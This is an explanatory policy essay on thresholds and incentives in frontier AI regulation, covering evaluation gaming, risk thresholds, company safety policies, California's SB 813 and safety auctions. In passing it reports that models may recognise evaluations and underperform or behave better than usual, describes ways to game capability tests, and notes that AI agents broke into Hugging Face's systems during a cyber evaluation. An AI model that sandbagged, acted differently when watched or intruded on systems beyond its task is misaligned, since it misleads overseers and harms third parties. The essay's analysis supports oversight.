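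A spending threshold also does not cover a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if such models spread widely, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own. They also discuss combinations, such as a law that applies to a whole company once it has trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. California's and New York's laws partly follow this design. They use compute and revenue to decide which developers are covered, then require those developers to publish a framework for managing their risks. A combined trigger leaves a company with several large models little to gain from shrinking one of them, but a company about to train its first has more reason to stay below the threshold, because that one run would bring the whole business under the law.

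## What happens when the threshold is an evaluation score?

Unlike a count of training compute, an evaluation only estimates how a finished model behaves, from a sample of tests that the developer often designs, runs and reports on itself. When a regulator sets a threshold on such a score, the developer can get onto the favourable side of it by changing the model or by gaming the test, which means improving the score without improving what it is meant to measure. Carmakers have gamed official tests on a large scale. The public record on AI developers is much shorter. It shows that OpenAI and Anthropic treated some models as dangerous before they had proof, and that Anthropic loosened its promises about what it would do if the danger grew.

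### A high score for safety, a low score for danger

Some tests, such as the 1,000 questions in the Chinese standard, measure safety, and the developer needs a high score to pass. Others measure dangerous ability, such as whether a model can break into a simulated computer network. The developer gains from a low score on those tests, because a high one obliges it to add safeguards or delay a release.

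| | Safety score | Dangerous-capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Result the developer wants | High | Low |
| Real change | Train the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably | Keep the relevant data out of training, so that the model never learns the skill |
| Gaming | Train on the test questions, or repeat the test until the model passes | Give the model few attempts, little computing power or poor tools |
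| What the wanted result leaves open | Whether the model fails on questions nobody asked | Whether the model would succeed with more help |

Suppose a model would answer 86% of all questions like those in the Chinese test acceptably, and the pass mark is 90%. If the developer has trained the model on 300 of the 1,000 test questions, and it now gets all of those right, its expected score is about 90.2%. A developer can also retake the test. A model with a true rate of 89% passes roughly one test in six by luck, so with four fresh sets of questions it has about an even chance of passing at least once.

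On a test of dangerous ability, the developer benefits from trying less. If a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts, sixty attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, but ten attempts have only a 40% chance. A developer that stops at ten will, more often than not, truthfully report that the model never succeeded.

In both kinds of test, the result the developer wants proves less than the opposite result. A model that completes an attack certainly has the ability, while a model that fails may only have lacked time or tools. Similarly, a thousand good answers don't rule out a flaw that one dangerous answer would establish.

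Faulty tests can also work against the developer. When test questions leak into a model's training data, which is known as contamination, they inflate dangerous-capability scores as well as safety scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because of concerns about contamination, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did far better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Commercial interests can also make a low score harder to defend, since a company that advertises its model as an excellent programmer will struggle to argue that the model is bad at finding software flaws.

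A model can also distort a test without anyone at the company intending it. Anterola and colleagues note that developers' recent reports describe frontier models as increasingly able to recognise when they are being evaluated. A model that does so might perform worse than it could on a test of dangerous ability, or behave better than usual on a test of safety. Either way, the developer gets the score it wanted and may not know it is wrong.

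### Cars that passed in the laboratory

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly half a million American diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during the tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen then said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

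Carmakers also gamed tests without secret software. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares the official fuel-consumption ratings of European cars with the fuel that about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands, mostly of company cars, used on the road. Cars released in 1998 used about 12% more fuel than their ratings, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Most of the increase in this gap came after 2007, when the EU announced its first binding limit on the average emissions of new cars. Carbon emission ratings are fuel-consumption ratings in different units. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in ratings since then was false.

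According to press and industry accounts, carmakers taped over gaps in the bodywork, removed mirrors and over-inflated the tyres of test cars, and the rules didn't expressly forbid it. The carmakers also paid the outside laboratories that ran the tests. Company-car drivers may not drive like everyone else, but that can't easily explain why the gap between test and road results grew so much, or why it grew for every large brand.

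Car buyers were best placed to complain about the gaming, but they may have had little reason to. In the published version of the study, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) find in simulations that buyers usually gained from the gaming even when it fooled them, because cheaper compliance lowered prices, while the climate damage fell on everyone else. If an AI developer gamed a test of whether its model helps attackers, its paying customers might likewise get a cheaper or less restrictive product.

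Crash tests show a subtler response. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Of the first eleven cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three earned one of the two best ratings. Carmakers then strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top driver-side rating, and only one did well enough for a top rating. Drivers were safer, so this wasn't strictly gaming, but the driver-side rating was a poor guide to how well a car protected the front passenger. An AI developer could similarly train a model to refuse the kinds of request that a test contains without training it to refuse closely related ones.

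### Why a charge on the same score would also be gamed

European countries based new taxes and subsidies on the same rating that the EU used for its limit. France began charging buyers of high-emission cars and subsidising cleaner ones in 2008, and Germany tied its annual road tax to the rating in 2009. We therefore can't tell from the Dutch figures whether taxes lead to more or less gaming than limits, only that gaming was widespread while both were in force.

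The earlier model, with its invented numbers, suggests how the two might differ. Real safety s costs the developer 50s² million dollars, and each unit of remaining risk costs outsiders $60 million. Suppose the developer can also raise its score by an amount g through gaming, at a cost of 100g² million dollars, so that

measured safety = s + g

With a pass mark of 0.6, the developer chooses the cheapest mix that adds up to 0.6, which is 0.4 of real safety and 0.2 of gaming. With a charge of $60 million per unit of measured risk, it buys more of each until the next unit would cost $60 million, which gives 0.6 of real safety and 0.3 of gaming.

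| Amounts in millions of dollars | Pass mark of 0.6 | Charge of 60 per unit of measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measured safety | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Real safety | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Spending on real safety | 8 | 18 |
| Spending on gaming | 4 | 9 |
| Charge paid | 0 | 6 |
| Harm to outsiders | 36 | 24 |

Developers game the evaluation more under the charge, because every increase in the score saves them money, whereas under the pass mark they gain nothing by scoring above 0.6. But real safety falls less under the charge, because developers still save money by making real improvements. Under the pass mark, a developer that has reached 0.6 by gaming can stop working on safety.

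The charge does worse as gaming gets cheaper. If gaming cost half as much, the developer paying the charge would raise its score to the maximum of 1, with 0.5 coming from real safety and 0.5 from gaming. If gaming cost nothing, real safety would fall to zero under either rule. Even in the case shown in the table, the government collects $6 million for $24 million of harm and believes the model is much safer than it is.

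### Setting the line on risk itself

A regulator cares about test scores only as a stand-in for risk, so it might prefer to limit the risk directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine that idea in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might limit how much a model may increase the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

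A risk threshold's main attraction is that it concerns the externality itself. A capability threshold can cover an ability that turns out to be harmless, and it can be strict about cyberattacks but lax about biological weapons without anyone noticing. Risk thresholds can use one unit for both, such as expected deaths. If a company sets the limit in advance, it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. And since the limit doesn't prescribe any safeguard, developers have a reason to look for cheaper or better ones. However, the limit gives them no reason to reduce risk further once they are under it.

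Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates depend heavily on models and expert judgement. A company can therefore choose convenient assumptions while appearing rigorous.

In the cyber model by Anterola and colleagues, whether a developer meets a limit on expected harm can depend on which estimate of the cost of cybercrime it uses. On their central assumptions, a leading AI model open to the public would add about $68 billion of expected harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' exposure to the AI model to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. That figure assumes that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the plausible range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Exposure would have to fall to 7.4% at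 the bottom of that range and to 0.74% at the top. A developer whose safeguards cut exposure to 5% would therefore pass using the $100 billion estimate but fail using the $500 billion one.

A company can also choose a convenient baseline. Many developers assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can let total risk rise unnoticed. If ten successive models each raise the existing risk by 5%, every one may look acceptable, but together they raise it by 63%. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies count their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

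They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also split a scenario into stages and give each stage to a different assessor. For a biological attack split into five stages, one person might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with obtaining materials, and so on. That makes it harder for one assessor to skew the combined estimate, but small biases multiply. If all five assessors underestimate the chance of success at their stage by 20%, the combined estimate is about 67% too low.

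Koessler and colleagues don't think risk estimates are reliable enough to decide releases. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

### One minimum for every company

Each company currently sets its own capability thresholds. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments and companies called for thresholds for severe risks, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that nobody has yet published a set that everyone accepts. Anterola and colleagues argue that the lack of a shared set puts careful companies under pressure, because a rival with a looser threshold can release sooner while claiming to be equally responsible. They propose common minimums and a shared way of measuring them, with companies still free to set stricter thresholds.

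Their lowest minimum for cyber risk uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it ever completed the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. No model from before 2026 had done so. In evaluations of two models released that April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

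The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to stop one lucky run from triggering the rule. But with the type of interval it names, a single success puts the lower end above zero regardless of the number of attempts, so one success triggers the rule. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would therefore trigger it far more often in sixty attempts than in ten. Anterola and colleagues would make evaluators fix the number of attempts beforehand, so whoever chooses that number strongly influences which models trigger the rule.

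Their proposal for automated AI research is easier to work through. The worry is that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that defences can't keep pace. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress at double the normal rate, which Anterola and colleagues take to mean for a year. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, which they take to mean three. Both come to the same amount of extra progress:

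- A year at double speed brings (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress.
- Three months at five times the speed bring (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of extra progress.

They propose the second version as the common threshold, and measure speed with an index that combines many benchmarks:

rate of progress = rise in a company's best score ÷ time between the two releases

Mythos Preview scored 161 on 7 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, the best Anthropic model that was at least three months older, had scored 145 when it came out 134 days earlier. A rise of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier models had improved by 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast, well short of five times.

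A company near this threshold could avoid crossing it by delaying a release. If Mythos had scored 31 points higher than Opus 4.5, progress would have been almost 5.2 times the trend, but releasing it five days later would have brought the figure just under 5. In the meantime, the company could use the model for its own research, which is where the danger would arise. Anterola and colleagues recognise the problem and would prefer to count from the date a model becomes available inside the company, though establishing that date may take an outside audit. The scores in their calculation also come from Anthropic's own version of the index.

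The threshold is meant to be one that every company should be willing to accept, which probably makes it easier to adopt but less likely to change anyone's behaviour. A rate of 2.66 is already above the doubling in Anthropic's policy. However, the policy's test also depends on whether AI plausibly caused the acceleration, and the rate covered only 134 days.

No law yet enforces a common minimum standard. As Anterola and colleagues point out, California's SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared standard. This gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

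### How OpenAI and Anthropic behaved near their own lines

A company whose model is close to a capability threshold might hide the result, declare a crossing before it is certain, or change the threshold. There is public evidence of early declarations and of changes.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold for biological risk, but it treated the model as High. Anthropic had done much the same in May 2025, when it provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its own lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's nearest equivalent threshold. The thresholds and models differ, so this doesn't show that DeepMind was less cautious.

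On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its safety policy. It had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and on 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had put at that level.

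The designation led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to limit access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. But the designation didn't stop the release, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough. A company has much less reason to hide that a model crossed a threshold if the result is a delay of weeks rather than the loss of the whole product.

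OpenAI also had reasons to be seen acting carefully. That July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for more urgent work on safeguards. After such an incident, concealing a dangerous result would have been much riskier.

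The case for releasing Astra depended partly on safety scores from OpenAI's own tests. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI has further safeguards for that reason, including monitoring. In another test, designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding security systems, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, but a model that had recognised the test could have produced the same result.

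Anthropic has run trials to measure how much its models help people plan work with dangerous biological agents, and it set a score of 2 in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, while the next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful. One would expect a company gaming its test to score just under the line, but Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small enough for chance to explain the pattern, and that Opus 4.6 may have recognised that it was in a trial. In any case, Anthropic kept its safeguards for the lower biological threshold in place throughout.

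The clearest change to a threshold system came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the pledge in earlier versions, which was to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it will try to follow if it is confident that other developers are following them too.

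Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a post accompanying the new version. Its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because models could pass the quick tests for biological knowledge without clearly being dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. In the policy, Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive making a similar point about competitors "blazing ahead".

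Anthropic mainly weakened the consequence of crossing a threshold, rather than moving the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company kept thresholds for biological weapons and automated research, and added regular public risk reports. It says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race on, hasn't yet arisen. But it also dropped cyber risk as a category, after earlier versions of its policy had left that threshold undefined. Two months later, Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network attack. OpenAI's policy called for new safeguards on GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's policy required nothing for Mythos because of that result.

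Anthropic has also questioned the wording of its higher biological threshold. In April 2026 it wrote that many existing models already gave "significant help" towards novel weapons if the phrase was read literally, but that this reading missed the risks it cared about and it would probably revise the text. It judged that its own model hadn't crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company wants to revise a threshold because it is badly worded or because it is inconvenient. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and frequent revision, even for good reasons, makes it harder to hold a company to its commitments.

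How burdensome each commitment was explains this record fairly well. Anthropic describes the safeguards it adopted in 2025 as affordable, and OpenAI could still release Astra after declaring it Critical. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping the promise it gave up. But the companies might have made the same choices because they had learned from experience, and two companies are too few to tell these explanations apart. None of these episodes shows a company hiding that a model had crossed a threshold, although successful concealment would leave no public record.

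### Making a score harder to game

A regulator can keep its test secret and replace it often so that developers can't train on the questions. But new tests are usually small. OpenAI's replacement benchmark had 20 flaws, and if a model succeeded on half of them, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good, and it doesn't help if a model can detect that it is being tested. Evaluators then need tests that closely resemble ordinary use, much as researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's emissions by measuring them on the road.

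Independent evaluators help only if they can report bad news without losing work. Europe's car-testing laboratories were separate companies but depended on carmakers for their income. Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest in some circumstances, but Anthropic appoints them, and in February it said that its current models didn't yet require such a review. Evaluators also need the developer's internal records for some tests. An outsider with the right equipment can run a simulated network attack without them, but can't find out how often a banned user gets past the developer's identity checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that even large companies will object that audits are too burdensome.

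Penalties for misreporting can be calculated in the same way as penalties for missing a pass mark. In the model above, gaming saves the developer $6 million under the pass mark and $9 million under the charge. If investigators catch one case in five, the penalties must exceed $30 million and $45 million respectively to deter gaming. But regulators can penalize only what a rule prohibits. Volkswagen's software was illegal, whereas the European rules didn't expressly forbid taping up a test car. Similarly, a developer that gives its model ten attempts instead of sixty hasn't misreported anything unless the rule specifies the number of attempts.

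The regulator can also decide who bears the uncertainty. Suppose that, to avoid stronger safeguards, a developer had to show with 95% confidence that its model completes an attack less than 5% of the time. The model would have to fail 59 times in a row, so ten attempts wouldn't be enough. This gives the developer a reason to run more attempts, whereas under a rule triggered by a single success, each extra attempt can only hurt it. OpenAI applied a looser version of this principle to itself when it acted because it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

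This approach would burden some models that are below the line. A model with a true success rate of 3% would succeed at least once in 59 attempts about five times in six. The approach also protects only against a model above the line passing by luck. A model with poor tools or too little computing power can fail all 59 attempts and still be dangerous when used with more of either. In the simulated network attack, raising the computing budget tenfold improved results by as much as 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The regulator would therefore have to specify the tools and the budget as well, and raise the budget as computing gets cheaper for attackers.

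## Can performance-based rules reward doing better than the minimum?

A rule can let developers choose their methods and still give them nothing for exceeding the required result. To reward better results, it has to offer something valuable for them, such as a prize, lighter supervision or an advantage over rivals. Several proposals would do this for AI. The case for them rests on economic models and experience in other industries, and there is almost no evidence yet from AI developers.

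### Free choice of method

Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review that the main attraction of performance standards is that firms can choose their own methods, so they can innovate and look for the cheapest way to comply. But in the earlier comparison of a pass mark with a charge, a cheaper way to meet the pass mark only raised the developer's profit.

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that the case for performance standards is still largely theoretical because researchers have done little to measure how well they work. He also warns that the standards vary too much to judge as a group. They differ in how close the required outcome is to the regulator's real goal. A limit on sulphur emissions is close to the goal of cleaner air, while a refusal rate on 300 test questions is far from the goal of preventing attacks. Standards also differ in who has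 to prove compliance, which can determine whether a developer has any reason to test more, as the earlier example of a model that must fail 59 attempts in a row suggested.

A performance standard can also lead firms to sacrifice something it leaves out. American regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, and some left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open them. A rule that counted only refusals would similarly favour a model that refused everything. The Chinese standard guards against this with a second set of questions that a model should answer, and lets it refuse no more than 5% of them.

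### A duty to manage risk

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that regulators can write good performance tests for general-purpose AI. A test of a car's brakes works just as well if the brakes use AI, because everyone knows what brakes are for. A general-purpose model has too many uses for one set of tests, and both the model and its uses keep changing. They prefer management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash. Each developer would manage its own risks, and regulators or outside auditors could inspect its records.

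There is evidence that requiring companies to plan how to prevent harm has reduced it in other industries. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food companies had to adopt safety plans. These requirements don't guarantee good results, though.

A duty to assess risk mainly changes what a developer knows, and has less effect on what it gains by acting. Suppose an assessment identifies two safeguards, each costing $2 million. The first would save the developer $3 million in lost business and compensation, so the developer installs it once it knows about it. The second would spare outsiders $5 million of harm but save the developer only $500,000, so the developer has no commercial reason to install it unless a regulator can require it. Planning may have worked in factories and food plants partly because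 it uncovered safeguards of the first type, such as ways to waste fewer chemicals, but many protections against AI misuse look more like the second.

Coglianese and Crum also suggest basing how strictly a developer is supervised on its past performance. A developer with a poor record might face more frequent monitoring or need the regulator's approval for its plan. This would reward each improvement that makes lighter supervision more likely. If stricter supervision costs a developer an extra $4 million a year, an improvement that raises its chance of lighter supervision by 25 percentage points is worth $1 million a year. The incentive ends once the developer reaches the lightest category, and it works only for harms common enough to show up in a record.

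### Private regulators and protected certificates

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, think governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI in detail and that industry lacks the accountability. Gillian Hadfield held a post at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Their system would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
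2. Private regulators apply for licences, and the government checks whether their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which.
4. The private regulators compete for customers by developing better methods, for example software that continuously samples a bank's transactions.

Letting developers choose among licensed regulators rewards cheaper and better oversight, which is different from rewarding safer products. Suppose complying with one regulator's rules would cost a developer $15 million and make its models safer than the government requires, while complying with another's would cost $12 million and just meet the requirement. The developer saves $3 million by choosing the second. It would save even more with a regulator that let it fall short, so the scheme depends on the government noticing and withdrawing that regulator's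 licence.

A government can spot a lax private regulator much more easily when the harm is fraud than when it is a catastrophe. Suppose the government will accept one catastrophe per 1,000 developer-years, and a private regulator allows ten times that risk. If it oversees ten developers for five years, there is about a 60% chance that no catastrophe happens and its record looks perfect.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, when users misused their models. The government would authorise several certifiers so that different approaches could compete, with safeguards to stop certifiers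 from competing by lowering their standards.

The protection gives developers a strong reason to reach the certified level and removes a reason to go beyond it. Both effects appear in the earlier model, which uses invented numbers. Safety level s costs the developer 50s² million dollars, and each unit of remaining risk causes $60 million of harm. Suppose all the harm comes from misuse and a certificate requires a level of 0.5.

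| Amounts in millions of dollars | Courts make the developer pay for half the harm | Courts make it pay for all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level without a certificate | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Developer's total cost without a certificate | 25.5 | 42 |
| Safety level with a certificate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer's total cost with a certificate | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Highest certified level it would accept | 0.71 | 0.92 |

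The developer takes the certificate in both cases. Safety rises if liability was previously weak and falls if it was strong. The developer stops at 0.5 because it no longer owes anything for the remaining harm.

The last row shows that the government could ask for much more. Even where liability is weak, a developer would accept a certified level of up to 0.71 in exchange for protection. But certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to keep the level low, so the level depends heavily on how well Ball's safeguards work.

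Ball's protection is narrower than the one in the table because developers would still be liable for accidents that didn't involve misuse, but that may not change the result. If accidents caused a third of the harm, liability for them would make each unit of safety worth $20 million to the developer, but at 0.5 a further unit costs $50 million.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 became an AI bill much like Ball's proposal. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces summaries of its successive drafts. In an early draft of the AI bill, certification gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

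By June 2026 the bill offered a different kind of reward. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a draft with a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded that minimum. Auditors could have certified that a developer had done better than the law required, but a developer between the two standards would have gained only by reaching the higher one.

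The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has neither the advanced standard nor the legal protection. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

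An audit therefore doesn't give a developer immunity, and a court may still ask whether the developer should have done more. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law firm's commentary, finds the exact meaning of the clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If courts give audits a lot of weight, the law could work somewhat like the abandoned presumption.

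The signed law doesn't reward exceeding the minimum either. The audits it covers assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and it doesn't require auditors to grade how far a company goes beyond compliance. Developers can pay their auditors at market rates, but they can't make payment depend on the result. An auditor that hopes for repeat business may still want to please its client, as Europe's car-testing laboratories did.

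No developer has had a chance to respond yet. An executive order of 18 September moved the agency's deadline for writing its criteria from 2028 to May 2027. The order also calls for advice by mid-November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

Published reviews might give developers a stronger incentive than certificates to exceed the minimum. The Assembly committee quotes a June 2026 Anthropic plan under which independent evaluators would examine a developer's risk report and publish any disagreements with it, including over the level of risk. Customers and insurers could then distinguish between companies that had all passed. The incentive would still depend on their caring about the difference, and the evidence on what users value leaves it unclear whether they would.

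### Standards that follow the best performer

A fixed minimum goes out of date as technology improves. Japan's Top Runner scheme, which began in 1999, updates its minimums as the market changes. For each category of appliance or vehicle, officials find the most efficient model on sale, allow for likely technical progress, and set a target that each manufacturer's products must meet on average by a date several years later. A manufacturer can keep selling an inefficient refrigerator if its efficient ones make up for it. The fines for missing the target are small, and the main sanction is that the government can publicly name the companies that miss it.

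Japan's economy ministry reported that the efficiency of air conditioners rose by about 68% between 1997 and 2004, close to the 66% it had expected. It reported a gain of about 55% for refrigerators between 1998 and 2004, compared with an expected 31%. These are before-and-after figures, so they include progress that manufacturers would have made anyway.

The scheme's measurements also had weaknesses. Japan changed its refrigerator test in 2006 because refrigerators used far more electricity in homes than their ratings implied. The same scheme included the fuel-economy targets that led Japanese carmakers to make some cars heavier.

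A standard that rises with performance can discourage improvement, which economists call the ratchet effect. Soviet factories that beat their production plan tended to get a higher plan the next year, so managers avoided beating it by much. The sociologist Donald Roy saw the same behaviour in an American machine shop in the 1940s, where workers on piece rates kept their earnings below about $1.25 an hour because they expected management to cut the rates if they earned more.

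An AI developer could face the same choice. In the earlier model, a safety level of s costs the developer with better methods 40s² million dollars a year. Suppose this developer could win a contract worth an extra $6 million by raising safety from 0.6 to 0.7 for one year. The improvement would cost $5.2 million, so the developer would normally go ahead and make $800,000. But if the regulator would then raise that developer's pass mark to 0.7 for the next three years, staying at 0.7 would cost another $15.6 million, and the developer would turn the contract down.

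The regulator can avoid this by basing each developer's target on its rivals' results, an idea the economist Andrei Shleifer worked out in 1985 for regulated monopolies. A developer's success then doesn't change its target, so the developer in the example takes the contract. But the regulator has to leave each developer's own results out of its target. If it used the average of five developers including this one, the target would rise by 0.02. That would cost the developer about $1 million a year for three years, more than it makes on the contract.

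Under Top Runner, the leader's product sets the target for everyone, including the leader. A leader that plans to keep selling its best product loses nothing directly when officials make its rivals match it, and it benefits if they have to spend heavily to do so. In the earlier model, for example, a rival with the old methods would pay $6.5 million to go from 0.6 to 0.7. A leading AI developer might therefore be glad to see its safety results become the standard, contrary to the earlier suggestion that it would want to hide them. It has more reason to hide them if it sells safety as a feature that others lack, or if officials add a margin for future progress that it would also have to meet.

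Comparing rivals also works badly if they can coordinate. Five developers that all expect each other to stay at 0.6 can keep the target there without a formal agreement, but hundreds of factories would find that much harder. The rivals need to be in similar positions too. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't monitor how people use it, so the results of a rival that keeps its model on its own servers may be an unfair standard for it.

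### An auction for safety

Bornstein and colleagues, whose baseline theorem has developers stop exactly at a pass mark, propose combining the mark with a contest between rivals. Their auction adds a prize for doing better:

1. The regulator announces the minimum, a deadline and a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model. This spending is its bid.
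3. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random and gives the prize to the developer of the safer model in each pair. Both developers may deploy their models.

Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers don't get their bids back, just as a developer can't recover what it has spent on safety research.

A developer doesn't know how much the prize is worth to its rivals, so it has to weigh extra spending against a better chance of winning. Bornstein and colleagues put all values on a scale from 0 to 1. In their simplest case, developers' total values are spread evenly over that scale, and the prize accounts for anything from none to half of a developer's total, again spread evenly. If p is the cost of meeting the minimum and v is what the prize is worth to a developer, the best bid is

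bid = p + v² × ln(p) ÷ (p − 1)

for any v up to half of p. With p = 0.5 and v = 0.2, this gives 0.5 + 0.04 × 1.386, or about 0.555.

If 1 on the scale stands for $100 million, the developer has to spend $50 million to pass, the prize is worth $20 million to it, and it bids about $55.5 million. The table shows why the developer doesn't bid more or less than this when its rivals follow the same formula.

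| Spending above the minimum ($ million) | Chance of winning | Expected value of the prize ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 28% | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 5.5 | 55% | 11.1 | 5.5 |
| 8.7 | 69% | 13.9 | 5.2 |

(The figures are rounded.) Spending another $3.2 million beyond the best bid would add only $2.8 million to the expected value of the prize.

The prize also draws in developers that would otherwise stay out. If deployment is worth $46 million to this developer, it won't spend $50 million to pass the plain minimum, because it would lose $4 million. The auction adds an expected net gain of $5.5 million, so the developer takes part for an expected profit of $1.5 million.

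Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%. They calculated these figures from their model of the auction, using assumed distributions of what developers value, although they call the results empirical. No developers took part, so the figures don't show whether real companies would bid this way.

In the earlier model, safety also rises by a smaller percentage than spending. Spending 20% more raises a developer's safety level by about 10%, from 0.6 to about 0.66. The developer in the auction example, which spends 11% more, would reach about 0.63.

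The size of the prize matters because, in this model, a developer never spends more on beating its rivals than the prize is worth to it. Bornstein and colleagues imagine a new Google AI model worth $3 billion to the company and a tax credit of $10,000. That credit would lead Google to spend less than $10,000 on additional safety. To get another $50 million of safety work from each leading developer, the regulator would have to offer prizes worth more than $50 million. Faster approval might be worth that much to a developer and cost the government little, but it could leave regulators less time to examine the winning models.

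### Can a regulator rank models by safety?

The auction needs one reliable safety score for each model. Bornstein and colleagues suggest combining several measures into one, and cite a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, as proof that comprehensive assessment is feasible. That index averages experts' grades for things as different as benchmark results and a company's preparations for extreme risks. It can distinguish a careful company from a careless one, but an auction needs scores precise enough to rank companies that are nearly level.

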